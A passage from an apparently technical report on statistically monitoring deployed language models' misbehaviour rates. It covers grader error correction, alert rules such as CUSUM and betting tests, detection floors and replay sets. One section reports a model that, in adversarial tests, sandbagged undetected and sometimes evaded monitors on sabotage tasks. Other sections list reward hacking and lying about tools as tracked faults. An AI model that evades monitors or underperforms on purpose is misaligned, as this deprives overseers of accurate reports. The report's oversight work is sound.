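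The method works much better when neither answer is rare. In simulations with true rates from 0 to 100%, 200 human labels, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored the grader's errors almost never did. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

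If people have to label thousands of responses anyway, the provider could drop the grader and use only their labels. Lee and colleagues find that using human labels alone would have been more precise on Chatbot Arena for each of the seven graders they tested, although GPT-4.1-mini did well enough on an easier benchmark to be worth using. For the rare fault in the example, their condition implies that the corrected grader is more precise than human labels alone only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 14 responses per 100,000, whereas the example's grader wrongly flags 100.

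Prediction-powered inference combines human and machine labels differently. It starts with the machine grader's rate and subtracts the grader's average excess over the human labels, measured on the responses that have both. For example, suppose the grader flags 118 per 100,000 responses overall. Among 10,000 responses that people also read, it flags 12, and people find two real faults. The excess is 10 in 10,000, or 100 per 100,000, so the estimate is 18 per 100,000. If people had found three faults, the estimate would have been 28.

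A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the machine labels only to adjust it. The size of the adjustment depends on a weight, which is set to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the grader adds mostly noise, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than the 1978 correction in large samples, and that no comparable method improves on PPI++ when labels are yes or no. The table applies their formulas to a true rate of 20 per 100,000, with 100,000 machine labels, 10,000 human labels and a sensitivity of 90%.

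| Method | Standard error at 99.9% specificity | Standard error at 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 11, but 98 too high on average | 5, but 8 too high on average |
| Human labels alone | 14 | 14 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 37 | 13 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 34 | 12 |
| PPI++ | 13 | 10 |

At 99.9% specificity, the 100,000 machine labels barely improve the human estimate. Cutting the grader's false flags tenfold helps more than any choice of method. The table's figures are also optimistic, because the formulas assume large samples and 10,000 random responses would contain only two faulty ones on average.

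For a rare fault, the provider can do better by having people read the flagged responses. These readers would find that 18 of the 118 are real faults and discard the false flags. The two faulty responses that the grader missed would remain among the 99,882 unflagged ones. The provider would therefore have a firm minimum for the sample but would still need a separate estimate of the grader's sensitivity.

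Common faults are far easier to measure. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the statistics library glide, simulates a support assistant that invents information in 28% of its conversations. Each week a grader labels 100 conversations, and people review 20 of them. The grader overstates the rate by 10 percentage points on average. The standard error for a single week is still about eight to ten points, so the tutorial's monitor pools data across weeks.

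*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the older correction. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. They then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, they repeatedly resampled whole papers, since pairs from one paper resemble each other, and also redrew the two error rates at random. This is sensible when similar pairs are common, but for a fault that occurs at a rate of 20 per 100,000, a grader with the same specificity would wrongly flag about 3,200 per 100,000.

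According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen formula when false flags reach about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's disagreement with people approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. It estimates the labeller's errors on items drawn the same way as the daily sample, because a test set chosen for convenience can give inaccurate error estimates.

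### When the grader or the model changes

A constant error is tolerable when the provider only wants to detect change. But if the provider switches to a better grader, and specificity rises from 99.9% to 99.95%, false flags fall from 100 per 100,000 to 50. The observed rate then falls from 118 to 68, and the chart shows an apparent 42% improvement on the day of the switch, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

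Regrading prevents this kind of false drift. The provider keeps its old samples and runs the new grader on them before comparing the periods. If the March count also falls from 118 to 68 under the new grader, the model has not improved. Running the old grader twice on the same responses is also a useful check, because a language model can label the same response differently each time.

OpenAI's graders changed after the original GPT-5 system card, so Williams and colleagues use recalculated GPT-5 results on a set of difficult prompts to make them comparable with later models' results. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues keep the labelling model's version fixed where they can, record which version produced each label, and periodically relabel old samples when a policy or prompt changes. They also relabel the same items when an alert fires, and experts check the flagged items that most affect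 the result before the company accepts the change as genuine.

Regrading requires stored conversations, which a provider may have promised to delete. If the provider keeps only the weekly totals, the rates before and after a change of grader aren't directly comparable. Having both graders label the same new responses during an overlap period at least shows how much the change shifts the measured rate.

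Freezing the grader only partly solves the problem, because its error rates also depend on the answers it grades. A new model might write longer answers or phrase its refusals differently, which might change the grader's mistakes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when someone measures a grader's errors on one model and reuses the result for another. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. In biology, one reused correction made the more accurate model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value.

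Fiedler measures a grader's quality by J, its sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect grader scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. With Mistral Large grading the biology answers, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides any mismatch between models by J, so a poor grader magnifies it. In one set of simulations, a large enough gap in J made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. He recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between models, with intervals.

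This advice suits exam scores better than rare faults. In the example above, the improved specificity raises J only from 0.899 to 0.8995, which is easy to miss. Yet if the provider kept using the old correction, the corrected rate would be minus 36 per 100,000. For rare faults, the false-flag rate itself needs to be checked again with each new model.

Recording errors can also look like drift. When Williams and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, they wrote down GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Against the wrong baseline, GPT-5.4's rate of 322 would have looked like a fourfold increase instead of a rise of a fifth. They found and corrected the error during the analysis.

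### Graders that read the chain of thought

The definitions of fabricated facts and evaluation awareness both depend on the chain of thought. The evaluation awareness category covers responses whose reasoning includes a statement that the model is being tested. A grader that reads only the answer can't apply either definition as written.

Williams and colleagues estimated how much reading the chain of thought helps a grader. They had OpenAI's models answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in live traffic. For the misalignment categories, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.5 on average when the grader could read the chain of thought and 3.1 when it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The comparison is also a weak test of the grader, because most of the error could come from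 using old public conversations in place of current ones. Without the chain of thought, graders may still detect some faults quite well and fail completely on others.

The chain of thought may also become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer reading its chain of thought is less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what appears there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

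Most of the evidence comes from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. These findings do not establish that Astra conceals faults from graders in ordinary conversations.

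For a misbehaviour rate, though, less informative reasoning would lower the grader's sensitivity and make the model look better. If sensitivity to fabricated facts fell from 90% to 60%, an observed rate of 322, all from real cases, would drop to about 215 with no change in behaviour. An alert rule that fires only on increases would miss the drop.

The same overview reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. This could be a real improvement, as OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest. But if the grader relied on the reasoning text, part of the drop could come from Astra writing less that reveals its misbehaviour, and the overview doesn't separate the two effects. OpenAI could check by comparing the fall in faults visible in the model's actions with the fall in faults whose detection depends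 on its reasoning.

### The detection floor

A grader can count only faults that somebody has already defined. To find new ones, Williams and colleagues run an automated audit that searches the sampled conversations for kinds of misbehaviour outside the 20 categories. The detection floor is the lowest rate at which a new kind of misbehaviour can occur and they can still expect the audit to find it.

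They assume that the audit will notice any new fault that appears at least m = 10 times in the sample. A fault with a true rate of θ appears a random number of times in N responses, following a binomial distribution. The danger is that a fairly common fault happens to appear fewer than ten times. They want at most a 5% chance of this happening to any new fault, and they allow for up to M = 10 different new faults. Dividing the 5% equally leaves each fault with a 0.5% chance of slipping through. The floor is the smallest θ that satisfies

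Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < m] ≤ α / M,

with α = 0.05. When θ is small, the answer depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases, Nθ. If a fault should appear 20 times on average, the chance of seeing nine or fewer is almost exactly 0.5%. So Nθ must be at least 20, and with N at about 700,000, θ is 20 / 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000 responses.

The same arithmetic gives the floor for other sample sizes. With 200,000 conversations, roughly what the study had for each of the earlier models, the floor is 10 per 100,000. With 100,000 conversations, it is 20 per 100,000, so halving the floor requires doubling the sample.

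The audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, any new fault in the sampled traffic was probably rarer than 2.9 per 100,000 responses. On a service that produces 100 million such responses a day, a fault just below that rate would occur nearly 2,900 times daily.

The weakest assumption is that the audit always detects a fault that has appeared ten times. If it detected only half of the cases, and needed to detect ten, the floor would double to 5.7. If it couldn't detect a fault, perhaps because the answers look fine and the reasoning text omits the evidence, a larger sample wouldn't help. The only evidence for good recall is one test on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, in which the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because the behaviour was relatively common.

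The floor doesn't apply to categories that already have their own grader. GPT-5.4's measured rate of evaluation awareness was 2.2 per 100,000, or about 15 responses in 700,000. A grader that checks every response for one specific fault can measure a rate that low if it makes almost no false flags.

Neither method can detect much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Sampling risky conversations more heavily could reveal rarer failures, but only those that somebody can guess how to look for.

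## Alert rules and thresholds

An alert rule specifies in advance how large a change in a measured misbehaviour rate warrants investigation. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives the general form, in which the provider chooses a threshold b and a statistic W that summarises the measurements so far, then raises an alarm at the first time t when W_t > b. The choice of W affects how often the rule gives false alarms and how long it takes to detect a real change.

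All the rules here use the same example, in which a provider grades 150,000 responses a week for a fault that occurs at a rate of 20 per 100,000. An average week therefore has 30 flagged responses. The provider wants to know if the rate doubles to 40 per 100,000, or 60 a week. For now, the example assumes that the grader makes no mistakes and that the count varies only by chance while the model's behaviour stays the same. The second assumption is badly wrong in practice, and the thresholds will have to widen when it is dropped.

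### Ceilings and ratios

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever r ≥ c, where c is a fixed ceiling. If c is 30 per 100,000, the alarm goes off at 45 flagged responses in a week. This happens by chance in about 0.6% of weeks when the underlying rate is unchanged, and in 98% of weeks when the rate has doubled. The rule is easy to explain, and c can be set at the level the provider considers unacceptable.

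A single ceiling can't work for many kinds of fault, though. At GPT-5.4's rates, unsafe self-harm answers could become eight times as common without reaching 30 per 100,000, while fabricated facts would exceed that rate every week. Each category needs its own ceiling, and somebody has to justify each number.

A ratio rule raises an alarm when r_now / r_baseline ≥ c, so it adjusts to each category's baseline rate. It is less reliable for rare categories because chance can change small counts by large factors. Williams and colleagues measured disallowed extremist content at 0.8 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2. At that rate, a weekly sample of 150,000 would contain 1.2 such responses on average and three or more in 12% of weeks. A rule that fires at double the baseline would therefore give about six false alarms a year for this category alone. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 5.6 times as high, but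 the GPT-5.2 rate corresponds to only about two responses in the 200,000 sampled.

Requiring the same ratio, a doubling, is far too lax for common faults. At 322 per 100,000, fabricated facts would appear about 480 times a week. A rise of a third would add 160 cases, about seven times the standard error, but would not trigger the alert. The ratio should also be smaller than the rise the provider wants to catch. If the rate in the main example exactly doubles, the count will still be below 60 in nearly half of all weeks.

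Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, repair the ratio rule by taking the uncertainty on both sides into account:

alarm if L_now > (1 + ε) × U_baseline.

L is a lower confidence bound on the present rate, U is an upper confidence bound on the baseline, and ε is the increase that the provider will tolerate. With only two extremist responses in the baseline, U would be far above the measured rate, so a handful of new cases could not set off the alarm. The rule also has versions for an absolute increase (L_now > U_baseline + ε) and for a fixed ceiling. The tolerance matters because the alarm is meant only for harmful changes, and a real change in the rate can be too small to matter.

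### Comparing two windows

The textbook way to compare two windows is a two-proportion test. With K₁ flagged responses out of n₁ in the baseline window and K₂ out of n₂ in the latest one, the provider computes

z = (K₂/n₂ − K₁/n₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ],

where p is the share flagged in both windows together. An alarm at z > 2.33 gives a one-sided error rate of 1%, meaning that an unchanged rate sets it off once in a hundred tests. If the baseline week had 30 flagged responses, the latest week needs at least 51.

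The sample size follows from the rise the provider wants to detect. For rare faults, each window needs about

n = (z_α + z_β)² (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

responses. Here z_α is 2.33 for the 1% error rate, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. Going from 20 to 40 per 100,000 gives 10 × 0.0006 / 0.0002², or about 150,000 responses in each window. This is where the example's weekly sample comes from.

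Much of that requirement comes from noise in the baseline. If the provider has graded enough earlier responses to know the old rate almost exactly, the latest window needs only about 62,000 responses. Alternatively, the provider can keep the window at 150,000 and lower the alarm threshold from 51 flagged responses to 44. The false-alarm rate stays at 1%, but the chance of catching a doubling in a full week rises from 80% to almost 99%. A long baseline is therefore an easy way to improve the test, as long as nothing important changed while the provider was collecting it.

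Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With about 10 million responses in each window, the test would usually detect a rise from 20 to 22 per 100,000, which hardly anyone would want to investigate. The provider then needs a tolerance like ε, because a statistically significant change may be too small to matter.

### How false alarms add up

A 1% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so the number of false alarms grows with the number of tests. A provider that tests 20 categories every day runs 7,300 tests a year and should expect about 73 false alarms, even if the system never changes. If the daily tests reuse an overlapping seven-day window, these alarms will cluster into fewer episodes, each lasting several days, but investigating them will still waste a lot of time.

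The provider can reduce false alarms by using stricter tests and larger samples. Limiting them to one a month across all 20 categories requires an error rate of about 0.16% per test, which raises the sample from 150,000 to about 215,000 responses per window. Limiting them to one a year requires about 300,000. Doubling the sample therefore lets the provider cut false alarms by a factor of 73, which seems worthwhile if the grading budget allows it.

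Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any test designed for one fixed sample will eventually give a false alarm if someone keeps applying it to a stream of data, even if the model never changes. In the glide tutorial, a simulated support assistant had a constant error rate of 28% for 50 weeks, below the alarm threshold of 30%. Computing a new confidence interval each week still gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50.

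Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a rule that checks for drift even more often. His streams were 1,200 items long, and at every fifth position a language-model judge scored an example that people had already rated. After each new score, a rolling z-test with a 5% error rate compared the judge with the human ratings. Although the judge had not changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the streams built from assistant responses and 67% of those built from summaries. In streams where the judge did change, some alarms that looked like correct detections came before the change. Li calls this test the industry default but offers no survey of companies to support that, though the test is easy to build into a dashboard.

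### Rules that add up small excesses

A weekly test ignores earlier weeks, so it can miss a count that is a little high for three weeks running, even if the three weeks together are quite unusual. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the excess. The method goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, which Xie cites among the foundations of change detection.

For daily counts K_t, the score is

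S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + K_t − k),

and the alarm comes when S_t reaches h. The allowance k lies between the normal and raised daily averages, so S tends to fall back to zero while behaviour is normal and to climb after a rise. The best choice for counts like these is k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the two averages. The example's 150,000 responses a week come to about 21,400 a day, with 4.3 flagged responses on a normal day and 8.6 after a doubling. The formula gives 6.2, which rounds to 6.

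The table shows an invented run with h set at 8, in which the rate doubles after the fourth day.

| Day | Flagged responses | Count minus 6 | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | +4 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | +1 | 7 |
| 8 | 9 | +3 | 10 (alarm) |

A rule applied to each day separately, with a 1% error rate, would need 11 flagged responses in a day to trigger an alert, and none of these days has that many.

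With these settings, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 680 days. The weekly test's rate is close to that, at once in 100 weeks (700 days), so it is fair to compare how quickly they detect a change. After a doubling, the CUSUM takes just under four days on average to fire, while a weekly count compared with the same well-estimated baseline takes about seven. Comparing each week only with the week before is worse than either, because a test that misses the first raised week will then compare one raised week with another and may never fire.

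The CUSUM is tuned to detect rises of a particular size. Six flagged responses a day corresponds to 28 per 100,000, so if the rate rises from 20 to 25 and stays there, the score will keep falling back to zero and may take a very long time to trigger an alarm. A provider that also wants to detect small, lasting rises can run a second CUSUM with a lower allowance and a higher alarm level. It can run another for decreases, since a fall in the measured rate may mean that the grader is no longer receiving some of its evidence.

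An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a close alternative. Each day the provider computes

E_t = λK_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1},

so that recent days count most and older ones fade. With λ = 0.2, the usual limit of three standard errors above normal is about 6.4 flagged responses a day, or 30 per 100,000. After a doubling, the average path of E crosses that limit at about the third day. The EWMA has the practical advantage that E is itself an estimate of the current rate, whereas a CUSUM score of 7 means little to anyone who didn't set it up. The usual limit assumes a symmetrical distribution, however. Counts this small are skewed towards high values, so the provider should check the false-alarm rate by simulation.

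Both rules need settings that suit the system they monitor. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied a CUSUM within long conversations, using thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini. For one of its quality measures, the detector did not transfer to other models. It also needed so many turns to warm up that it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the planned change began at turn 34. With only 18 changing and 12 stable conversations per model, the exact detection rates are unreliable, but the results show that copying the threshold h from another monitor is risky.

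### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

The CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever giving one, however long it runs and however often someone looks. The test is usually explained as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case the stake can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

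In the example, the provider can multiply the stake each day by

2^K × e^(−4.3),

which is how much more likely a count of K is under the doubled rate than under the normal one. If the doubling comes on the first day of monitoring, the stake typically reaches 100 within about four days. But a normal day multiplies it by about 0.27. After 30 normal days there is almost nothing left, and a doubling on day 31 would take nearly four weeks to bring the stake back up to 100.

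The logarithm of this stake is the CUSUM score in other units, except that the CUSUM never goes below zero. This floor lets the CUSUM react quickly after a long quiet period, but it also means that false alarms eventually occur. The provider has to choose between the two methods, although there are compromises. Li sets the size of each bet from past observations, which loses less when nothing is happening. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when the first of them fires. The natural measure of false alarms is then the average time until one occurs, as with a CUSUM.

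Li's comparison favours the betting approach. His test gave false alarms 3% of the time. On the same streams, the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, gave them 8% and 3% of the time on the two datasets, after he had calibrated it on separate streams. When he replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient model, the betting test detected the change in 97% and 83% of streams, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley. These results come from simulations by the method's inventor, using average quality scores. Rare faults produce very different data, and the gap there could be much smaller.

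Other results show that detection can be slow. In Farran's benchmark tests, an anytime-valid monitor detected about as many changes as the strongest alternatives, but took substantially longer when a change affected only part of the range of inputs. In the glide tutorial's second simulation, the error rate starts to climb after week 15 and passes the 30% threshold in week 18. The monitor raises its alarm in week 38, when the true rate is about 55%, even though its confidence level is only 70%. Part of the delay comes from having just 20 human labels a week. The rest arises because the monitor tracks the average over all weeks since the start, which doesn't pass 30% until week 25.

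The confidence bounds also need care when faults are rare. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine machine labels with a few human ones and raise an alarm when L_now > U_baseline + ε. They mention, but do not adopt, a simple way to get U from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured rate, where δ is the accepted chance of error. With 150,000 baseline responses and δ = 0.5%, that margin is 420 per 100,000, or 21 times the rate in the example, so the alarm would be valid but useless. Bounds that adapt to the low variance of a rare fault are much tighter, and a provider that uses an off-the-shelf anytime-valid monitor should check which kind of bound it uses.

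### Week-to-week variation

All the thresholds so far are valid only if an unchanged system has a fixed rate and counts vary around it only by chance. In practice, the rate also changes as people ask for different things, so a threshold based on sampling error alone will be too tight.

Fault rates can apparently move a lot within a single deployment, since OpenAI found that the median variation within one deployment exceeded the median change between neighbouring ones. System prompt updates confound that comparison, and sampling error probably contributes a good deal to the variation, although Williams and colleagues left out weeks with less than half the usual sample. For GPT-5.2, they had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks. If the weekly rates come from those conversations, a fault at 5 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week, and its measured rate could easily triple by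 chance. Each provider therefore has good reason to measure its own variation rather than rely on OpenAI's figure.

Suppose eight baseline weeks, with 150,000 responses each, had 22, 41, 28, 35, 19, 38, 25 and 32 flagged responses. The mean is 30. If the counts varied only by chance, the variance would also be about 30, because the variance of a count of rare independent events equals its mean. The actual variance is 61, so the rate itself must be changing. The weekly standard deviation is 7.8, compared with the 5.5 expected from chance alone. With the earlier threshold of 44, the provider would get false alarms in about 4% of weeks, four times as many as planned.

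A wider limit takes both the extra variance and the short baseline into account:

limit = mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/m),

where s is the standard deviation of the weekly counts, m is the number of baseline weeks, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For eight weeks and a 1% error rate, t is 3.0 and the alarm moves to 55. If half a year of weekly counts had the same mean and variance, the limit would be about 50. Eight weeks is a small sample from which to estimate a variance, so the limit itself is rather uncertain.

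The wider limit makes the monitor less sensitive. If the weekly swings grow in proportion to the rate, a doubling of the rate has about a two-thirds chance of triggering the alarm in any one week, down from 99%. Grading more responses reduces the sampling error but not the real week-to-week variation, which in this example has a standard deviation of about 19% of the rate. Even with an unlimited sample, a single week's rate would have to be more than 40% above the baseline to be significant at the 1% level. CUSUM settings need the same correction, because several weeks with high rates in a row can look like a lasting rise.

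If the baseline weeks include several system prompt edits, the edits will inflate the variance, and the alert limit may become so wide that the next harmful edit triggers no alert. It is better to estimate the variance separately within periods that have no recorded changes and then average the results, although this requires a reliable record of changes.

### Faults confined to part of the traffic

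A total rate can hide a serious local problem. Suppose the fault becomes ten times as common in 1% of traffic, perhaps among users of one language or one software version, and stays the same everywhere else. The total becomes

0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 200 = 21.8 per 100,000.

Although the affected users encounter the fault ten times as often as before, the expected count in the weekly sample rises only from 30 to 32.7, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting the increase by comparing two windows would take about 13 million responses in each.

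Monitoring the slice separately works far better, even though it contains only 1,500 of the week's responses. The provider would expect 0.3 flagged responses there in a normal week and 3 after the rise. An alarm set at 3 flagged responses has a 58% chance of catching the problem each week. But if the provider divides its traffic into 100 such slices and monitors 20 categories in each, it runs 104,000 tests a year. The table assumes that every category has a normal rate of 20 per 100,000 and that the counts vary only by chance.

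| Alarm when a slice has at least | False alarms a year, all slices and categories | Chance of catching a tenfold rise in one week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 flagged responses | 374 | 58% |
| 4 flagged responses | 28 | 35% |
| 5 flagged responses | 1.6 | 18% |

An alarm threshold of 4 looks like the best of these for most purposes. It produces about one false alarm every two weeks and will usually catch a lasting problem within a month. The provider can improve the results in all three rows by grading more responses from small slices, or by running a CUSUM in each slice so evidence builds up across weeks.

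Li found the same effect with quality scores. He lowered the quality of responses on one topic only, in a way that the weaker judge, which scored every item, couldn't detect. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of this change, even when a stronger judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor with a separate test for each combination of six topics and five quality measures did detect it. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%, each of the 30 tests had to reach a stake of 300 instead of 10. Because stakes grow by multiplication, reaching a stake 30 times higher takes only about two and a half times as much evidence. Each slice of traffic must still have enough data to provide that evidence.

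Slices help only if one of them roughly matches the fault. A provider should probably choose a few dozen in advance, because searching thousands of combinations afterward will always turn up something that looks alarming.

### Rolling and fixed baselines

The provider also has to choose what counts as normal. A rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous four weeks, adjusts automatically to new users and new habits, but it also adjusts to slow deterioration. If the rate grows by 2% a week, it will rise from 20 to 56 per 100,000 in a year. Yet each week's expected rate will be only about 5% above the average of the previous four weeks, which is too small a difference for any reasonable threshold to trigger an alert.

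With a fixed baseline of 30 flagged responses a week, the same growth reaches the chance-based threshold of 44 after about 19 weeks and the wider threshold of 55 after about 31. But fixed baselines go out of date. Xie cites work on multi-agent systems, where fixed baselines may be inadequate because the agents learn and the inputs adapt to them. Teams usually keep both a rolling baseline, to detect sudden changes, and a fixed one, to show how far the rate has moved in total. Anyone who resets the fixed baseline should record why, since a reset can easily hide a bad trend.

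A baseline taken after a release also includes any fault that arrived with the new model. A monitor that started with GPT-5.4 would treat its rates of calculator hacking and lying about tools as normal, although in Williams and colleagues' data both were about three times GPT-5.2's rates of 11.0 and 65.0 per 100,000. So the provider should keep the previous model's rates as a second baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* found a similar problem on a much smaller scale. In one experiment, answers began to get worse at the first turn, even in the conversations that were supposed to define stable behaviour. For one quality measure, most configurations then had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

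### Responding to an alert

When real changes are rare, most alerts can be false even if the test is accurate. If a real doubling begins in one of every 200 category-weeks, only about a third of alerts from a test with a 1% false-alarm rate and 99% power will be real. A provider that withdrew an update after every alert would be wrong about two times out of three.

Confirming each alert on a fresh sample prevents most false alarms. If the provider grades another 150,000 responses and again requires at least 44 flagged ones, an unchanged rate will trigger both alerts about once in 10,000 tries, while a real doubling will trigger both 97% of the time. About 98% of confirmed alerts will then be real. False alarms would drop from 73 a year to fewer than one, but the provider would have to do 73 extra rounds of grading. These figures assume an accurate baseline. If the baseline count was low by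 chance, both samples will look high, and the second test will add little evidence of a real change.

A fresh sample from the same week can show whether the first sample was unlucky, but not whether the week itself was unusual. Responses from the following days can show whether the rise has lasted. The provider should estimate the size of the rise from the fresh sample alone, because the first sample was flagged for being high.

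A drift alarm may reflect a change in the judge that grades the model's outputs, so the judge needs checking before the alarm is attributed to the model. Li has the current judge continuously re-score a fixed set of human-rated examples, which changes in the product cannot affect. If the judge's scores on that set shift at about the same time as the main alarm, he attributes the alarm to the judge. When he gave the judge a stricter prompt, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses. With only 50 reference examples, scored a quarter as often, the main monitor usually fired long before the check did. In a simulated version of such a change, the method then wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 98 of 120 runs.

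How quickly people should act depends on the harm. A confirmed rise in calculator hacking can probably wait until the next working day, but a rise in unsafe self-harm answers can't. Severe faults are often so rare that statistics are little help in detecting a rise. At 3.7 per 100,000, the weekly sample would contain between five and six self-harm cases on average. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would be 13, and a doubling of the rate would reach it in only about a third of weeks. Somebody can read six conversations in an afternoon, so for the most serious tier, people should read every flagged case and be able to act on one bad example without waiting for the rate to rise.

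Xie lists recalibration, a fallback, auditing, human review, and suspending a particular feature as possible responses to an alarm. Rolling back to the previous version is often the safest response when the rise began with an update, as OpenAI found in April 2025, but it doesn't help if the rise came from a change in the users. A rollback can also bring back faults that the update had fixed, so the provider should compare the old version's rates in all categories, not only the one that set off the alert. The provider also has to keep the old version ready to serve.

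Someone must also have the authority to act on an alert. Participants in the NIST workshops asked "Who's responsible for remediating incidents?" and "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and Rao and colleagues record both as open questions. A workable rule names a person for each category, gives that person a deadline, and states which actions they can take without further approval. Otherwise, people who may have good reasons to want to keep the update will start discussing whether a rise is serious only after the alert.

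Outsiders could judge whether such rules are strict enough if laboratories published their alert thresholds. Williams and colleagues give rates for 20 categories but no rate at which OpenAI would open an investigation. Their published threshold of 2.9 per 100,000 is the detection floor for new faults, not a trigger for investigation. It is unclear whether any other laboratory has published an alert threshold for live misbehaviour rates. The figures in the research literature, such as Podkopaev and Ramdas' warning when accuracy drops below 80%, are illustrations rather than recommended limits.

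## Offline replay of recorded conversations

Alert rules apply to responses that users have already received, but offline replay lets a provider test a candidate before release or recheck the current system after an edit. The provider can run a fixed set of prompts repeatedly or regenerate responses in recent conversations.

### Fixed prompt sets

A fixed set of prompts can reveal changes in the system but not in what users ask for, because the prompts are the same in every run.

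Repeating the prompts also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a model fails 60 prompts out of 1,000 in one week and 78 the next. If the provider treats the two weeks as separate samples, z is only 1.6, well below the 2.33 needed for a 1% error rate. But it can also check which prompts changed. Say that 30 went from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass. If the system were unchanged, a prompt would be equally likely to flip in either direction, so

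z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) = 2.8,

which is enough for an alert. The other 958 prompts gave the same result both times and add no noise.

OpenAI calls its main fixed set for disallowed content the Production Benchmarks. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it consists of difficult conversations from real traffic, built around cases where existing models did not yet respond ideally. OpenAI introduced it because models scored too well on an older set for the results to be informative. The score is the share of responses that do not break policy.

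These scores are a poor measure of how often a fault occurs in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed response to 21% of the harassment prompts, while its rate in live traffic was 63.4 per 100,000, over 300 times lower. The scores can, however, show that a new model has become worse at something. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the score for gore fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and to about 0.6 for the two smaller ones. OpenAI runs the set without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, so a fault in those safeguards would not affect the score.

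In practice, a supposedly fixed test set soon changes. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a score of 0.979 for violent illicit behaviour. The July card reports 0.940 for the same model, so the measured share of unsafe responses nearly tripled, from 2.1% to 6.0%. This could be real drift, since OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, but it also warns that its graders and datasets change over time. The hate score rose from 0.868 to 1.000. OpenAI had traced the low April score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

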